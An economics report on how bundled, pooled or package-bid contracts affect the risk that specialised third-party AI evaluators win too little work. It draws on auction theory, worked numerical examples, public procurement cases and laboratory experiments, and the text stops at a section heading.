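# Bundled and pooled contracts for third-party AI evaluation: whether they protect specialised firms from winning too little work

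## What the exposure problem is and how AI evaluations are bought

Third-party AI evaluators test advanced AI models that they did not build and check the safety practices behind them. They sell this work to developers, the few companies that produce frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the best current performance. Most private evaluators are non-profits, and many are specialised firms with expertise in one or a few risk areas, such as biological weapons, cyber attacks or deceptive behaviour by the model.

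A specialised firm must pay for its experts and tests whether it wins one contract or six, and it has few possible clients. Auction economists call a related difficulty the exposure problem. Their usual remedy is to let sellers name a single price for several contracts together. If this also works for AI evaluation, developers could keep specialised firms solvent by bundling or pooling their contracts. Whether it works depends a good deal on what the buyers combine.

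### What an evaluator does and what it pays for

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sorts third-party evaluation into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work by rerunning selected tests, asking whether they measure the danger in question, or reviewing the argument that leads from the test results to the decision to release. In robustness work, the evaluator uses its own methods, which may include attacks on the model's safeguards. Supplementation is extra help, such as a biosecurity specialist designing a test that the developer's staff lack the knowledge to write.

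An audit is more demanding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Developers were mostly buying evaluations of models.

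Some of an evaluator's costs stay the same however many contracts it wins. The largest is probably staff. People who combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in biology or cyber security are rare, according to the Forum, and need dedicated training. A firm can hardly hire such a person for three weeks and then let them go. Tests are another fixed cost. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has its own suite of tasks for measuring how far a model can carry out AI research unaided, and such a suite can be used on more than one developer's model. Security is also a fixed cost, because the Forum expects evaluators to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it.

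Other costs arise only with a contract: computing time, weeks of staff work on the particular model, negotiating terms, and drafting a report. Brundage and colleagues list some of the problems that take up staff time. Bugs in the developer's interface may appear only after hours of testing, the developer may limit queries to a very low rate, and an update to the model halfway through can invalidate earlier results.

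The two kinds of cost are not sharply separated. A test suite loses value if a developer trains a later model on its questions, and developers often decline to guarantee that they won't, so part of the "fixed" cost recurs. A secure room that satisfies one developer may not satisfy another. Fixed costs also depend on the type of work. A firm that reruns a developer's own tests needs few of its own, while a firm that does open-ended testing has to build a suite first. A firm that spends more on things several contracts can share depends more on winning several contracts.

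Developers do not, as a rule, buy this work at auction. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations that run almost always under one-to-one, confidential contracts, whose terms on scope, access and publication outsiders rarely see. Participation is voluntary, and the developer has considerable influence over timing and scope. The testing window rarely exceeds a few weeks and sometimes shrinks to days. So an evaluator sells short pieces of work, one client at a time, out of a permanent establishment. (Philanthropy pays for part of that establishment, which complicates the picture.)

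### Two bus routes and one depot

Bus services offer a simple example of the exposure problem. Suppose a city puts two bus routes out to tender as separate lots, which are parts of a tender that the buyer can award individually. An operator from outside the city would need a depot, which costs £200,000 a year and which it would open only if it won at least one route. Running each route costs a further £300,000 a year. The operator's total annual cost would be £800,000 for both routes and £500,000 for one, because even a single route requires the whole depot.

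The operator can safely bid £500,000 per route. But two local firms that want one route each might bid £450,000 apiece, and the city would then pay £900,000 for a service that the operator could have run for £800,000. So the operator may be tempted to bid £420,000 per route. If it wins both, it makes £40,000 a year. If it wins only one, it loses £80,000 a year for as long as the contract lasts. The lower bid is worthwhile only if, whenever the operator wins anything, it wins both routes at least two times in three.

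The exposure problem is the risk that a bidder who prices each contract on the expectation of winning several will win too few and make a loss. *The Benefits from Bundling Demand in K-12 Broadband Procurement* (Aryal, Murry and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that best fits suppliers, the risk of winning contracts that do not cover the fixed cost of infrastructure. Bus operators reason in much the same way. *Auctioning Bus Routes* (Cantillon and Pesendorfer, 2004), a study of London's route tenders, reports that operators who offered a discount for several routes cited shared depot overheads, spare vehicles and better working schedules. It also warns that a discount does not prove a saving, because a bidder can have purely strategic reasons for offering one.

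Much of the theory comes from auctions in which the bidders are buyers, especially sales of radio spectrum to telephone companies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives an example with two licences. One bidder values the pair at 100 but a single licence at nothing, while a rival wants only one licence, either one, and will pay up to 75 for it. The best outcome gives both licences to the first bidder. But the rival can push the price of each towards 75, and the first bidder would then have to pay nearly 150 for licences it values at 100. It may end up with a single licence it can't use if it keeps bidding, but if it holds back it loses licences that it values more than anyone else does. Suppliers bidding for contracts have a similar problem. A firm that bids low in the hope of winning several contracts can end up working at a loss, and bidding higher to avoid that risk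 can lose it work that it could have done at the lowest cost.

Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, trace the exposure problem to uncertainty about final prices, not to fixed costs alone. A bidder who knew the final prices could work out whether the whole set was worth having, and stay away if it wasn't. Likewise, the bus operator would face no exposure problem if it knew in advance which routes it would win. A firm can still fail for lack of work without an exposure problem. If the city has only one route to offer, and that route cannot cover the cost of a depot, no tender design will make it profitable. The distinction matters for AI evaluation, where an evaluator may be short of contracts because it cannot predict which ones it will win, or because developers are buying very little.

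### Three arrangements that pass for bundling

As a remedy, auction designers proposed the package bid, an all-or-nothing offer for a set of contracts that the seller chooses. The outside bus operator could then offer £840,000 for both routes or nothing. It would beat the two local firms at £900,000 and could never be left with a depot and only one route. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, use the term "combinatorial" for auctions that accept such offers. Bulow and colleagues describe the exposure problem as the driving force behind attempts to design these auctions. *Mutually Destructive Bidding* (2000), a study of the American spectrum auctions, had already argued that simpler formats would have difficulty assigning licences efficiently when licences are worth more together.

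Chile buys school meals this way. *The Design of Combinatorial Auctions for Procurement* (Olivares, Weintraub and colleagues, 2011) describes a yearly auction in which a catering firm may bid for any combination of one to eight districts, and the government accepts or rejects each offer as a whole. A firm can submit thousands of offers, so it doesn't have to guess which combination will suit the government.

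Package bids can put small firms at a disadvantage. *Free Riding in Combinatorial First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Maréchal and Morand, 2009) models a two-part contract in which two small firms each have the technical skill for one part and a large firm bids for the whole. The small firms win only if their combined price is below the large firm's, but each would prefer that the other lower its price. This is known as the threshold problem. A biology evaluator and a cyber evaluator competing against a generalist would face much the same problem.

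In a buyer-set bundle, by contrast, the buyer alone decides which contracts to group, and awards them as one. London did this with its "mobility routes", services for wheelchair users that ran once or twice a week, because each was too small to be a contract by itself. The bundle reduces a firm's exposure if it matches the set of contracts over which the firm can spread its fixed costs. Otherwise, the firm must take on work it is bad at, find a partner, or not bid.

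The match seems to have been good in New Jersey. In 2014 the state grouped the internet contracts of schools that volunteered into four regions, and suppliers had to bid for every participating school in a region. The schools were also pooling demand, which means buying together, whether the work then goes to one firm or to many. Aryal and colleagues compared participating schools with the rest before and after the change, and estimate that joining cut the price by about $10 per megabit per second per month, from about $27. The cut was nearly $13 for the service that required a regional hub, which had a high fixed cost, but they found no significant effect on the price of the basic service, which ran over existing lines.

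We would expect that contrast if suppliers had been pricing in the risk of building a hub for too few schools. It does not prove that they were, because schools chose whether to join and the two services differ in more than fixed cost. Suppliers also knew when they bid that a school could still walk away after the award, so even this bundle did not guarantee how much work they would get.

Matching the bundle to the firm is harder in AI evaluation. A biology evaluator spreads its fixed costs by running similar tests for several developers, but a single developer would naturally bundle every kind of test on one model, with biology, cyber attack and deception in the same contract. That bundle gives the biology evaluator no additional biology work and requires skills it lacks. The firm might still get a share as a subcontractor, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be common while few organisations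 have the full range of expertise. A package bid for biology tests at four developers would suit the firm better, but it can make one only if the four developers buy through a common process, and at present each buys alone.

A common fund pools money but does not combine contracts. Several payers contribute, and a body other than the developer under evaluation pays the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues mention industry-wide levies and pools that a regulator would run. They are concerned about independence, because an evaluator that competes for contracts from the company it judges has a reason to please that company. They cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example of this problem. The idea was not designed to reduce exposure. A fund would remove most of a firm's risk if it paid the firm to keep a team ready, but would leave that risk about the same if it bought one test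 at a time from whichever firm was cheapest.

### Less risk for a firm, or more firms

Bundling or pooling could protect specialised evaluators by reducing a firm's risk of making a loss, or by keeping several specialised firms in business through repeated rounds of contracts, and it might do one without the other.

A large bundle can give the winner enough work but weaken the wider supplier base. A firm that wins one of New Jersey's regions has a full order book, while the losers must wait for another chance, and Aryal and colleagues note that a very large bundle may be beyond the smaller suppliers. London's transport authority seems to have weighed a similar concern when it decided how many routes to offer at a time, since large auctions might have put off small operators. Olivares and colleagues point out that giving all the work to one or two firms may be cheapest this year, but firms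 that have sat idle find it hard to compete with the incumbents in later years. Chile therefore capped the number of meals that any one firm could win, which protects the supplier base at the risk of losing some savings from scale. Conversely, donors could keep half a dozen evaluators in business for years while every one of them lost money on its contracts.

The survival of specialised firms matters for reasons beyond price. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors because different firms use different methods and relying on a few repeat auditors raises the chance of a single point of failure. A bundle that protected one generalist but left no other firms would lose most of this benefit.

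Direct evidence on AI evaluation is scarce. Brundage and colleagues found little empirical work on alternatives to payment by the developer, and they recommend no particular model until there is more. Because contracts are confidential, outsiders also lack the prices they would need to repeat the New Jersey comparison for AI evaluators. Any answer has to draw on related evidence, such as auction theory, laboratory experiments and the record of other public buyers, and then be checked against what little is known about how evaluators earn their money.

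## Theory: when bundled contracts lower a firm's risk and when they raise it

A bundle can protect a firm or endanger it, depending on how many contracts the firm needs to cover its fixed cost and when it has to pay that cost. In an invented example, a biology evaluator has a fixed cost of 4 a year (in arbitrary units of money) for staff, tests and a secure room. Each contract pays 2.5 and costs a further 1 to carry out, which leaves 1.5 towards the fixed cost. Six contracts come up during the year, and the firm has a 1/2 probability of winning each one, independently of the others.

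Two contracts bring in 3 towards the fixed cost, which leaves the firm with a loss of 1. Three bring in 4.5, so the firm needs at least three contracts to make a profit.

### Six contracts, grouped four ways

Suppose the fixed cost is sunk, meaning the firm pays it before learning what it has won. The buyers can award the six contracts singly, in three pairs, in two triples or in one bundle. The firm wins each award with probability 1/2 whatever its size, so it wins three contracts on average under every grouping. Its expected profit is therefore 3 × 1.5 − 4 = 0.5 in each case, but its chance of a loss varies considerably with the grouping.

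Six single awards have 64 equally likely outcomes, and the firm makes a loss if it wins fewer than three contracts. It wins none in 1 outcome, one in 6 and two in 15, so it makes a loss in 22 of the 64, or 34.4%. Three pairs have 8 equally likely outcomes, and the firm needs to win two pairs to avoid a loss. It wins no pair in 1 outcome and one pair in 3, so the chance of a loss is 50%. With two triples, the firm makes a loss only if it fails to win either, and the chance of that is 25%. With one bundle of six, the chance of a loss is 50%, because the firm makes a loss if it fails to win the bundle.

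Now suppose the fixed cost is avoidable, so the firm pays it only after winning work. A year without work then costs nothing, and the firm makes a loss only if it wins some work but not enough to cover the fixed cost. With single contracts, this happens in the 21 of 64 cases where the firm wins one or two (32.8%). With pairs, it happens in the 3 of 8 cases where the firm wins just one pair (37.5%). A triple or a bundle of six covers the fixed cost by itself, so the chance of a loss is zero for both.

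| Grouping | Chance of a loss, fixed cost sunk | Chance of a loss, fixed cost avoidable | Chance of no work | Expected profit, fixed cost avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six single contracts | 34.4% | 32.8% | 1.6% | 0.56 |
| Three pairs | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| Two triples | 25% | 0 | 25% | 1.50 |
| One bundle of six | 50% | 0 | 50% | 2.50 |

A bundle helps when one award covers the firm's fixed cost. A bundle of three is large enough to do this. Pairs are not, and they also give the firm fewer separate chances to win than single contracts, so they are worse than no bundling. A bundle of six covers the fixed cost with plenty to spare, which is ideal for a firm like the bus operator in the earlier example, which would open its depot only after winning a route. But with bundles of six, a firm that must keep its staff between awards would have a full payroll and no income in half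 of all years. An evaluator is probably closer to this position, because its specialists are scarce.

The size of the loss matters too, and it weakens the case for triples. A firm that misses both triples loses the full 4, whereas its most common loss with single contracts is 1. If the firm has reserves of 2 and bids for single contracts, it exhausts its reserves only when it wins one contract or none, which happens 10.9% of the time. The chance of exhausting them is 12.5% with pairs, 25% with triples and 50% with the bundle of six. Each increase in bundle size raises this risk, even the one that lowers the chance of a loss. Triples suit a firm with a sunk fixed cost only if its reserves, or a donor, can carry it through a whole year without work.

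A firm with an avoidable fixed cost also has to decide whether to bid at all. *Simultaneous Bidding with a Fixed Charge if Any Bid is Successful* derives a simple rule for choosing which auctions to enter that holds whatever the chances of winning. In the invented example, with single contracts, the firm should bid for all six or for none. Bidding for one contract loses it 1.25 on average, because a win would bring in 1.5 and trigger a cost of 4. Bidding for five loses 0.125 on average, while bidding for all six makes a profit on average. If one of the six developers stopped buying, the firm should not bid for the other five either.

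### Correlated demand, lower prices, more rivals and guarantees

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A firm with a good name may win work from several developers at once, and it may lose all of them after a public mistake. Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, and that the firm wins each award with probability 3/4 in good years and 1/4 in bad years. With a sunk fixed cost, the chance of a loss rises from 34.4% to 43.4% for single contracts and from 25% to 31.3% for triples, while pairs and the bundle of six stay at 50%. In the extreme case, where the firm wins everything or nothing, grouping the contracts does not change its risk. Negative correlation can lower the risk. If the developers took turns, so that the firm won exactly three contracts every year, it would make 0.5 every year without any bundle.

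Bundling does not help when the total amount of work shrinks. If buyers offer four contracts instead of six, the firm expects to win two and to lose 1, however the buyers group them.

A buyer with more contracts to offer may also insist on a lower price. In this example, even an 8% discount, to a price of 2.3, means that three contracts contribute only 3.9 towards a fixed cost of 4. The firm then makes a loss unless it wins both triples, so with a sunk fixed cost its chance of a loss rises from 25% to 75%. Its expected profit also becomes slightly negative, and regrouping the contracts at the same price would not change that.

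Larger awards may attract stronger rivals or rule out weaker ones. *Division into lots and competition in procurement* (Grimm, Pacini and colleagues, 2006) points out that the size of each lot determines which suppliers have the capacity to compete for it. A specialised firm may or may not have the capacity for a larger lot. If new rivals cut its chance of winning a triple from 50% to 40%, its chance of a loss becomes 36%, slightly higher than with single contracts and the old rivals, and it loses 0.4 a year on average.

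A minimum guarantee deals with the risk more directly. Suppose the developers together paid the firm 4 a year for standing capacity, plus 1.17 for each contract instead of 2.5. Their average bill would stay at 7.5, because three contracts at 2.5 cost the same as 4 plus three at 1.17. The firm's average profit would stay at 0.5, and it would never make a loss, even in a year with no orders. The developers would bear the risk instead, since they'd sometimes pay for an idle team. The firm would also have little financial reason to look for extra work, because each contract would add only 0.17 to its profit. Still, the guarantee works better for a firm with a permanent staff than any grouping in the table.

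### What firms bid when they want several contracts

The example holds the price fixed, but in a tender the firms set their own prices with the exposure problem in mind. *Simultaneous Auctions with Synergies* (Krishna and Rosenthal, 1995) works out how bidders should bid when they cannot make package bids. In the basic model, prompted by American spectrum sales, a seller offers two objects at the same time. Local bidders want one particular object, and global bidders want both. If one object is worth x to a global bidder, the pair is worth 2x plus a fixed bonus. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder for each object pays the second-highest bid. In a tender, the global bidder would be a firm with a fixed cost to spread across contracts, and bidding aggressively would mean asking a low price.

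Krishna and Rosenthal solve one case exactly. It has two global bidders, plus one local bidder for each object. Single-object values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a global bidder gets a bonus of 1 for winning both objects. A global bidder who values one object at 0.3 should bid about 0.88 for each. If it wins only one and pays 0.7, it loses 0.4. It can also lose money after winning both, since the pair is worth 1.6 to it and could cost up to 1.76. The bids are still sensible because the chance of getting the pair cheaply makes up for these losses on average. A global bidder who values one object at 0.1 is less likely to win both and should bid about 0.38 for each, well under half of the pair's value.

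Krishna and Rosenthal also find that each global bidder should bid less aggressively when there are more global bidders. A slightly higher bid that beats a local bidder wins one object, which may complete the pair and so earn the whole bonus. But another global bidder will have bid the same amount for each object, so beating it tends to win both objects together, and the bonus has to cover two higher bids instead of one. This second case becomes more common as the number of global bidders grows, so the bonus supports a smaller increase in each bid. For evaluation contracts, this suggests that adding more firms with fixed costs to spread would make each of them bid more cautiously, although the buyer might still get a lower winning price from the larger field.

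Krishna and Rosenthal also consider objects sold one at a time, which is how developers usually buy evaluations. In the first sale, a global bidder adds a premium to its bid for the prospect of winning the second, and it can lose this premium if the second sale goes badly. If it wins the first object, it can bid for the second knowing that a win will complete the pair. In their simulations, selling the objects one after the other raised more money when the bonus was small, and selling them together raised more when it was large. If the same holds for tenders, buyers facing firms with large fixed costs could get lower prices by coordinating their award dates, even if they combine nothing else.

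Package bids remove the risk of winning only part of a set. In a draft of *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) show that when a bidder values items more together than apart, there may be no set of item prices at which each item has exactly one willing buyer. They therefore designed an auction in which bidders can bid on any packages they like in each round. After each round, the auctioneer provisionally accepts the combination of compatible bids with the highest total. Earlier bids stay open, so a losing bid can win later when someone else bids for the remaining items.

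*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2002), the published version, has an automatic agent bid on each bidder's behalf. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the auction's equilibria lie in the core, which means that no group of bidders could strike a deal with the seller that all of them preferred to the result. This holds even when items are worth more together. Their proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium requires the items to be substitutes, which contracts are not for a firm with a fixed cost to spread across them. Bidders also need to know what each package is worth to them. Twelve licences make 4,095 possible packages, and even six contracts make 63. A small evaluator with a few senior staff would have to pick a handful to cost properly and hope that they were the relevant ones.

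A simpler safeguard is to let bidders withdraw, which the American spectrum regulator began to allow in some circumstances in 1994. If the firm in the invented example could hand back its contracts free of charge whenever it won fewer than three, and could avoid its fixed cost by doing so, it would never make a loss on single contracts, and its expected profit would rise from 0.56 to 1.03. The buyers would then have to find another firm at short notice.

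A right to withdraw and a package bid both do little for a firm whose fixed cost is sunk. Such a firm would never use a right to withdraw, because it has to pay wages anyway and each contract brings in 1.5 towards them, so winning two is better than winning none. A package bid for three contracts protects it from winning only two, but winning none would be worse, and the firm still loses 4 if the bid fails. Auction theory's usual remedy therefore suits a firm that can avoid its fixed cost far better than one with a permanent team.

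### Two specialists against one generalist

The threshold problem can cancel the benefit of package bids for specialised firms. In another invented tender, a developer wants biology tests and cyber tests. A generalist with costs of 9.8 bids 10 for the pair. A biology specialist with costs of 4 bids 5, and a cyber specialist with costs of 5 bids 5.5. The specialists' bids total 10.5, so the generalist wins, even though the specialists could have done the work for 9.

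To win, the specialists had to lower their combined price by a little over 0.5, and their profit margins totalled 1.5. The biology firm could have made the whole cut itself by bidding 4.45, which would have left it a profit of 0.45. But it would have earned more if the cyber firm had made most of the cut, and it did not know what the cyber firm would bid. The cyber firm had even less reason to lower its price, because making the whole cut itself would have meant bidding below its costs. In the extreme case, one small firm can leave the whole cut to the other. *Essays on Package Auctions* (Baranov, 2011) gives the example of a sale where a large bidder offers 5 for two items, one small bidder offers 6 for the first item, and another offers nothing for the second. The two small bidders win, and the second pays nothing.

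Maréchal and Morand modelled this problem for sealed tenders in which each firm knows its own costs but not whether they are high or low compared with its rivals'. The more uncertain firms are about costs, the more tempted each small firm is to leave the price cut to the other. This temptation seems likely to be strong in AI evaluation, because confidential contracts hide what rivals charge. Risk aversion weakens it, because a more risk-averse firm cuts its price further to improve its chances of winning. That helps small firms to win, but it also means that the firms least able to bear a loss give up most of their margin. How the buyer divides the contract affects the problem only if firms differ in risk aversion, in which case the problem shrinks if the more risk-averse small firm competes for the larger part.

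In the invented tender, the generalist's win at 10 is outside the core, because the developer and the two specialists could all have gained by agreeing on a total price of 9.6. An auction in open rounds would let the specialists see that they were 0.5 short, although each could still wait for the other to lower its price. They could also bid jointly and beat the generalist at a profit with any total between 9 and 10. *When Fewer Bids Increase Competition* (Albano, Ferrarese and Pezzuto, 2025) shows that in a tender for a single lot, a merger can lower the price the buyer pays even if it saves no costs, although buyers tend to worry when rivals combine.

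Whether buyers should allow package bids therefore depends on which of the two problems is larger. Baranov compared first-price auctions with and without package bids, and found that allowing them can make the result much more efficient when bidders face a large exposure risk and less efficient when they don't. Buyers of AI evaluation could also accept packages that cover one risk area at several developers and refuse those that cover several risk areas. The generalist could then still bid for all the biology work, but it would have to beat the biology specialist on that work alone.

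### How a buyer divides the work

A buyer may also leave open whether one firm or two will do the work. *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) studies a tender where two suppliers each name one price for the whole order and another for half of it, and the buyer takes the cheapest combination. The buyer doesn't know in advance whether one supplier or two would be cheaper. In the invented example, that depends on whether fixed costs are sunk. If two firms already have teams in place, dividing the six contracts between them adds nothing to the year's costs. If each firm would have to set up a team after winning, dividing the contracts adds 4. The paper counts only the costs a supplier adds by producing, so its model allows for a supplier that also has a fixed cost it can't avoid in the period.

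Officials who run such tenders complain that suppliers "bid to lose", asking a high price for the whole order so that the buyer will split it and give each of them a comfortable half. Anton and colleagues do find that suppliers with high costs all ask the same price for half the order, while those with low costs compete for the whole. But the buyer splits the order only when two suppliers can produce it more cheaply than one, and a single supplier wins more often than is efficient. The buyer pays less than in a winner-takes-all tender when it splits the order and more when it does not. If splits are likely enough, the buyer and the suppliers can all be better off, so a high price for the whole order is poor evidence that the format has failed.

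Those gains come from cases where two suppliers are cheaper than one. An evaluator's fixed costs often make one firm cheaper, but a buyer can have its own reasons for wanting two. *Combinatorial First-Price Auctions* (Kokott, Bichler and Paulsen, 2017) shows that adding a fixed penalty to every offer for the whole order leads suppliers to bid as they would if they became less efficient at full scale. In one of the paper's cases, the whole order costs a supplier between 100 and 140, half of it costs 52% as much, and the penalty is 25. Even if one supplier has the lowest possible cost and the other the highest, the two halves cost 124.8 in total, just under the 125 that the cheaper supplier's cost for the whole order comes to with the penalty. A developer or regulator that valued a second opinion could set a penalty to reflect that value. It would want at least three bidders, though, because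 if there are only two, either can block a split by asking too much for its half. Kokott and colleagues also tested this problem in the laboratory.

Pooled demand gives the buyer more power over this choice, which it may use against the suppliers. *Block sourcing* (Bru, Cardona and Sákovics, 2018) considers a central purchaser, such as a health board buying for several hospitals, whose suppliers face higher costs for each extra unit they produce. The paper shows that the purchaser does better by awarding most of the work in a few oversized lots, with one or two fewer lots than suppliers, and buying the rest on the open market than by spreading the work evenly.

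Another example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Three suppliers can each produce q units at a cost of q²/2, and the purchaser needs six units. On an open market, each supplies two units at a price of 2 per unit and earns a profit of 2, and the purchaser pays 12. Now the purchaser offers one lot of three units and buys the other three on the market. The two suppliers that do not win the lot produce 1.5 units each, the market price falls to 1.5, and each earns 1.125. The winner cannot earn more than that, because one of the others would have undercut it, so the lot costs the purchaser 5.625, which is the production cost of 4.5 plus a profit of 1.125. The purchaser's total bill falls to 10.125, while the real cost of production rises from 6 to 6.75.

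Every supplier's profit falls by almost half, including the winner's. The model has no fixed costs, but if each supplier had fixed costs of 1.5 a year, all three could survive on the open market and none could under the purchaser's scheme. The model also assumes that unit costs rise with volume, which may not be true of an evaluator until its staff are fully booked. Even so, the example shows that a central purchaser could design large lots that save it money by leaving every supplier worse off.

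Groups of separate buyers can have a similar effect if they promise to use one supplier. Dana (2012), in *Buyer groups as strategic commitments*, shows that even a small group whose members have different preferences can make sellers compete harder on price by committing to buy from only one seller. Chen and Li (2013), in *Group Buying Commitment and Sellers’ Competitive Advantages*, find that the commitment benefits buyers when the competing products are of similar quality, which is a doubtful assumption for evaluators who use different methods. *On the unprofitability of buyer groups when sellers compete* (2019) finds that, without the commitment, forming a group has no effect if unit costs never rise with volume and hurts the buyers if they do. It would therefore have no effect if evaluators have a setup cost followed by a constant cost per contract. So developers that pool their demand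 but keep their own choice of evaluator should not count on a discount. If they get one by committing to a single evaluator, the other firms will receive none of the group's work.

### When the losers leave

A firm that wins nothing this year may close before it can bid again. Suppose two identical firms compete for the six contracts in the invented example, both with sunk fixed costs, and a firm closes after any year without work. If all six contracts are in one bundle, only one firm is left after the first year. With two triples, there is an even chance each year that one firm wins both, so the chance that both firms are still open after three years is 1 in 8. With single contracts it is about 91%, provided smaller losses don't close a firm sooner. Triples gave the individual firm its lowest chance of a loss, but they are much worse than single contracts at keeping both firms open. A limit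 of one triple per firm would keep both open, and each would make 0.5 every year.

It would also cost more than using a single firm, which could do all six contracts for 10. Two firms need 14, because each has its own fixed cost. At a price of 2.5 per contract, the developers pay 15 in total, 5 more than the least a single firm could accept. On one year's costs alone, fixed costs of this size favour a single supplier, so the case for several evaluators has to rest on later competition or the value of different methods.

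*Split-Award Auctions for Supplier Retention* models the value of keeping suppliers for later competition. Suppliers' relative costs change at random from one period to the next, so this year's loser could be next year's cheapest. If the buyer awards everything to one supplier, the losers leave, and the buyer then has to pay to find and approve replacements. Splitting the award keeps those suppliers, at a higher price today. The best split minimises total long-run cost, so it depends on how expensive replacements are. Replacing an evaluator could be expensive if every newcomer has to build its own tests and satisfy each developer's security staff.

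Experience adds to the problem, because a firm that wins early learns to do the work more cheaply and becomes harder to challenge. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds, in a two-period model with learning and entry costs, that buying from two suppliers lowers the total expected cost in some cases. But *Multiple Source Procurement Competitions* (Seshadri, Chatterjee and Lilien, 1991) shows that offering several awards, while attracting more bidders, can also lead them to raise their prices, which offsets part of the benefit. Two firms that are each certain to win one triple have hardly any reason to bid low.

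Giosa's *Division of Public Contracts Into Lots and Bid Rigging* critically examines two rules of thumb that procurement economists have for dividing contracts into lots. A buyer should offer fewer lots than it expects bidders, so that colluding firms can't each take one. It should also offer at least one more lot than there are established firms, and reserve that lot for newcomers. Both rules are hard to follow in a field with few firms. With two established evaluators, the buyer would need at least three lots and therefore at least four bidders, two of them new. Giosa adds that the rule about the number of bidders is no guide to how large each lot should be. That omission would be serious in the invented example, because dividing six contracts evenly into three lots would put two in each, and a newcomer that won the reserved lot would earn 3 towards a fixed cost of 4.

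## Controlled experiments on package bids and on paying auditors from a common pool

In a laboratory auction, students bid for real money and the experimenter assigns each of them a cost. This makes it possible to see whether bidders with a fixed cost to spread protect themselves with high prices or bid low and lose money. Students have done both, and much seems to depend on whether they are allowed to bid below cost and how easily they can work out what a bid is likely to earn.

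### One price for any quantity

*Procurement Auctions with Avoidable Fixed Costs* (Elmaghraby and Larson, 2011) reports an experiment on three auction formats in which suppliers incurred costs only if they sold something. The suppliers were 114 undergraduates at the universities of Maryland and Virginia, who played in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round a buyer needed three units, and each supplier could make up to two. At one end of the cost range, a supplier paid 100 whether it made one unit or two, so its whole cost was fixed. At the other end, a supplier paid 50 for one unit and 150 for two. The cheapest way to fill the order was usually to buy two units from the supplier with the largest fixed cost and one from the supplier with the smallest.

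In the first format, which 39 students played, a supplier named one price per unit and had to make whatever quantity the buyer then ordered. The lowest bidder sold two units, the next lowest sold one, and both received the second-lowest bid for each unit. Suppose the bids were 70, 80 and 85. A supplier with a fixed cost of 100 would receive 160 and make a profit of 60 if it had bid 70. If it had bid 80, it would receive 80 and lose 20, and it could not avoid that risk by offering to make either two units or none.

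The other two formats let suppliers name one price for a single unit and another for a pair. The buyer could not take half of a pair, so an offer for a pair was a package bid. In one of these formats (36 students), every winner received the same price per unit, and in the other (39 students), winners received the prices they had asked for. The table gives averages per auction in laboratory money. An efficiency of 1 means the cheapest combination of suppliers did the work, and 0 means the result was no better than a random choice.

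| Format | Buyer's bill | Suppliers' production cost | Profit per supplier | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for any quantity | 186.4 | 190.1 | −1.2 | 0.36 |
| Package bids, same price for all winners | 212.0 | 176.5 | 11.8 | 0.80 |
| Package bids, winners receive what they asked | 192.3 | 172.7 | 6.5 | 0.91 |

Suppliers lost money on average only in the format without package bids. Theory had predicted a profit of 3.7 there, so sensible risk-taking alone does not explain the losses. Suppliers with the largest fixed costs lost money on average, and so did those with middling costs, who were seldom the best choice for one unit or for two.

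The buyer, however, did best in the format that hurt the suppliers, because it paid them less than the work cost. Moving from the first format to the third would have raised the buyer's bill by about 3% while cutting the real cost of production by 9%. A developer that looked only at its own bills would have no reason to make that move until its evaluators began to go out of business, which the experiment did not allow suppliers to do.

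Students barely improved with practice. In the first format, they earned $1.49 each less than theory predicted over the first 15 rounds and $1.43 less over the last 15. Elmaghraby and Larson calculate that a student who always chose the best bid against the rivals she had already met would have earned about $1.64 more over the 30 rounds, enough to turn the average loss of $0.52 into a profit.

Elmaghraby and Larson doubt that the students were gamblers, because the same explanation would have to cover the second format, where students avoided mild risks that would have paid well. They attribute most of the trouble to the difficulty of the task. In the first format, the profit from a given bid varied so much from round to round that students could learn little from past results. Students also tended to think about the profit from one quantity, such as a pair, and forget what would happen if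 they won the other, so they ran into the exposure problem through simple oversight. The published version, *Explaining deviations from equilibrium in auctions with avoidable fixed costs* (Elmaghraby and Larson, 2012), also compares faulty calculation with a dislike of volatile results as explanations.

An evaluator with an accountant should calculate better than an undergraduate who has only a minute. But the students saw the winning price after every round, whereas an evaluator that loses an AI contract may never learn what the winner charged.

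In Katok and Roth's (2004) experiment, which Elmaghraby and Larson summarise, one large bidder, who valued two units more highly together, competed against small bidders who followed simple rules. When prices rose during the auction and the large bidder risked winning only one unit, it bid less than it should have, which reduced the seller's revenue. In a format that let it control its quantity, it lost money less often and the units more often went to the right bidders. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why bidding was timid in this one but reckless in the other.

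Package bids may also help less when several buyers are buying at the same time, as AI developers are. Elmaghraby and Larson describe experiments in which three or four buyers traded with three or four suppliers, whose only cost was a fixed one that they avoided if they sold nothing. Van Boening and Wilcox (1996) allowed only prices per unit, and the market kept swinging between good and bad outcomes. Durham and colleagues (1996) then let suppliers charge a fixed fee plus a price per unit, and the swings continued. When Van Boening and Wilcox (2005) let suppliers offer set quantities at set prices, efficiency improved modestly. So letting suppliers make offers that reflected their costs was not enough to stabilise a market in which no single buyer compared all the offers.

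### When nobody may bid below cost

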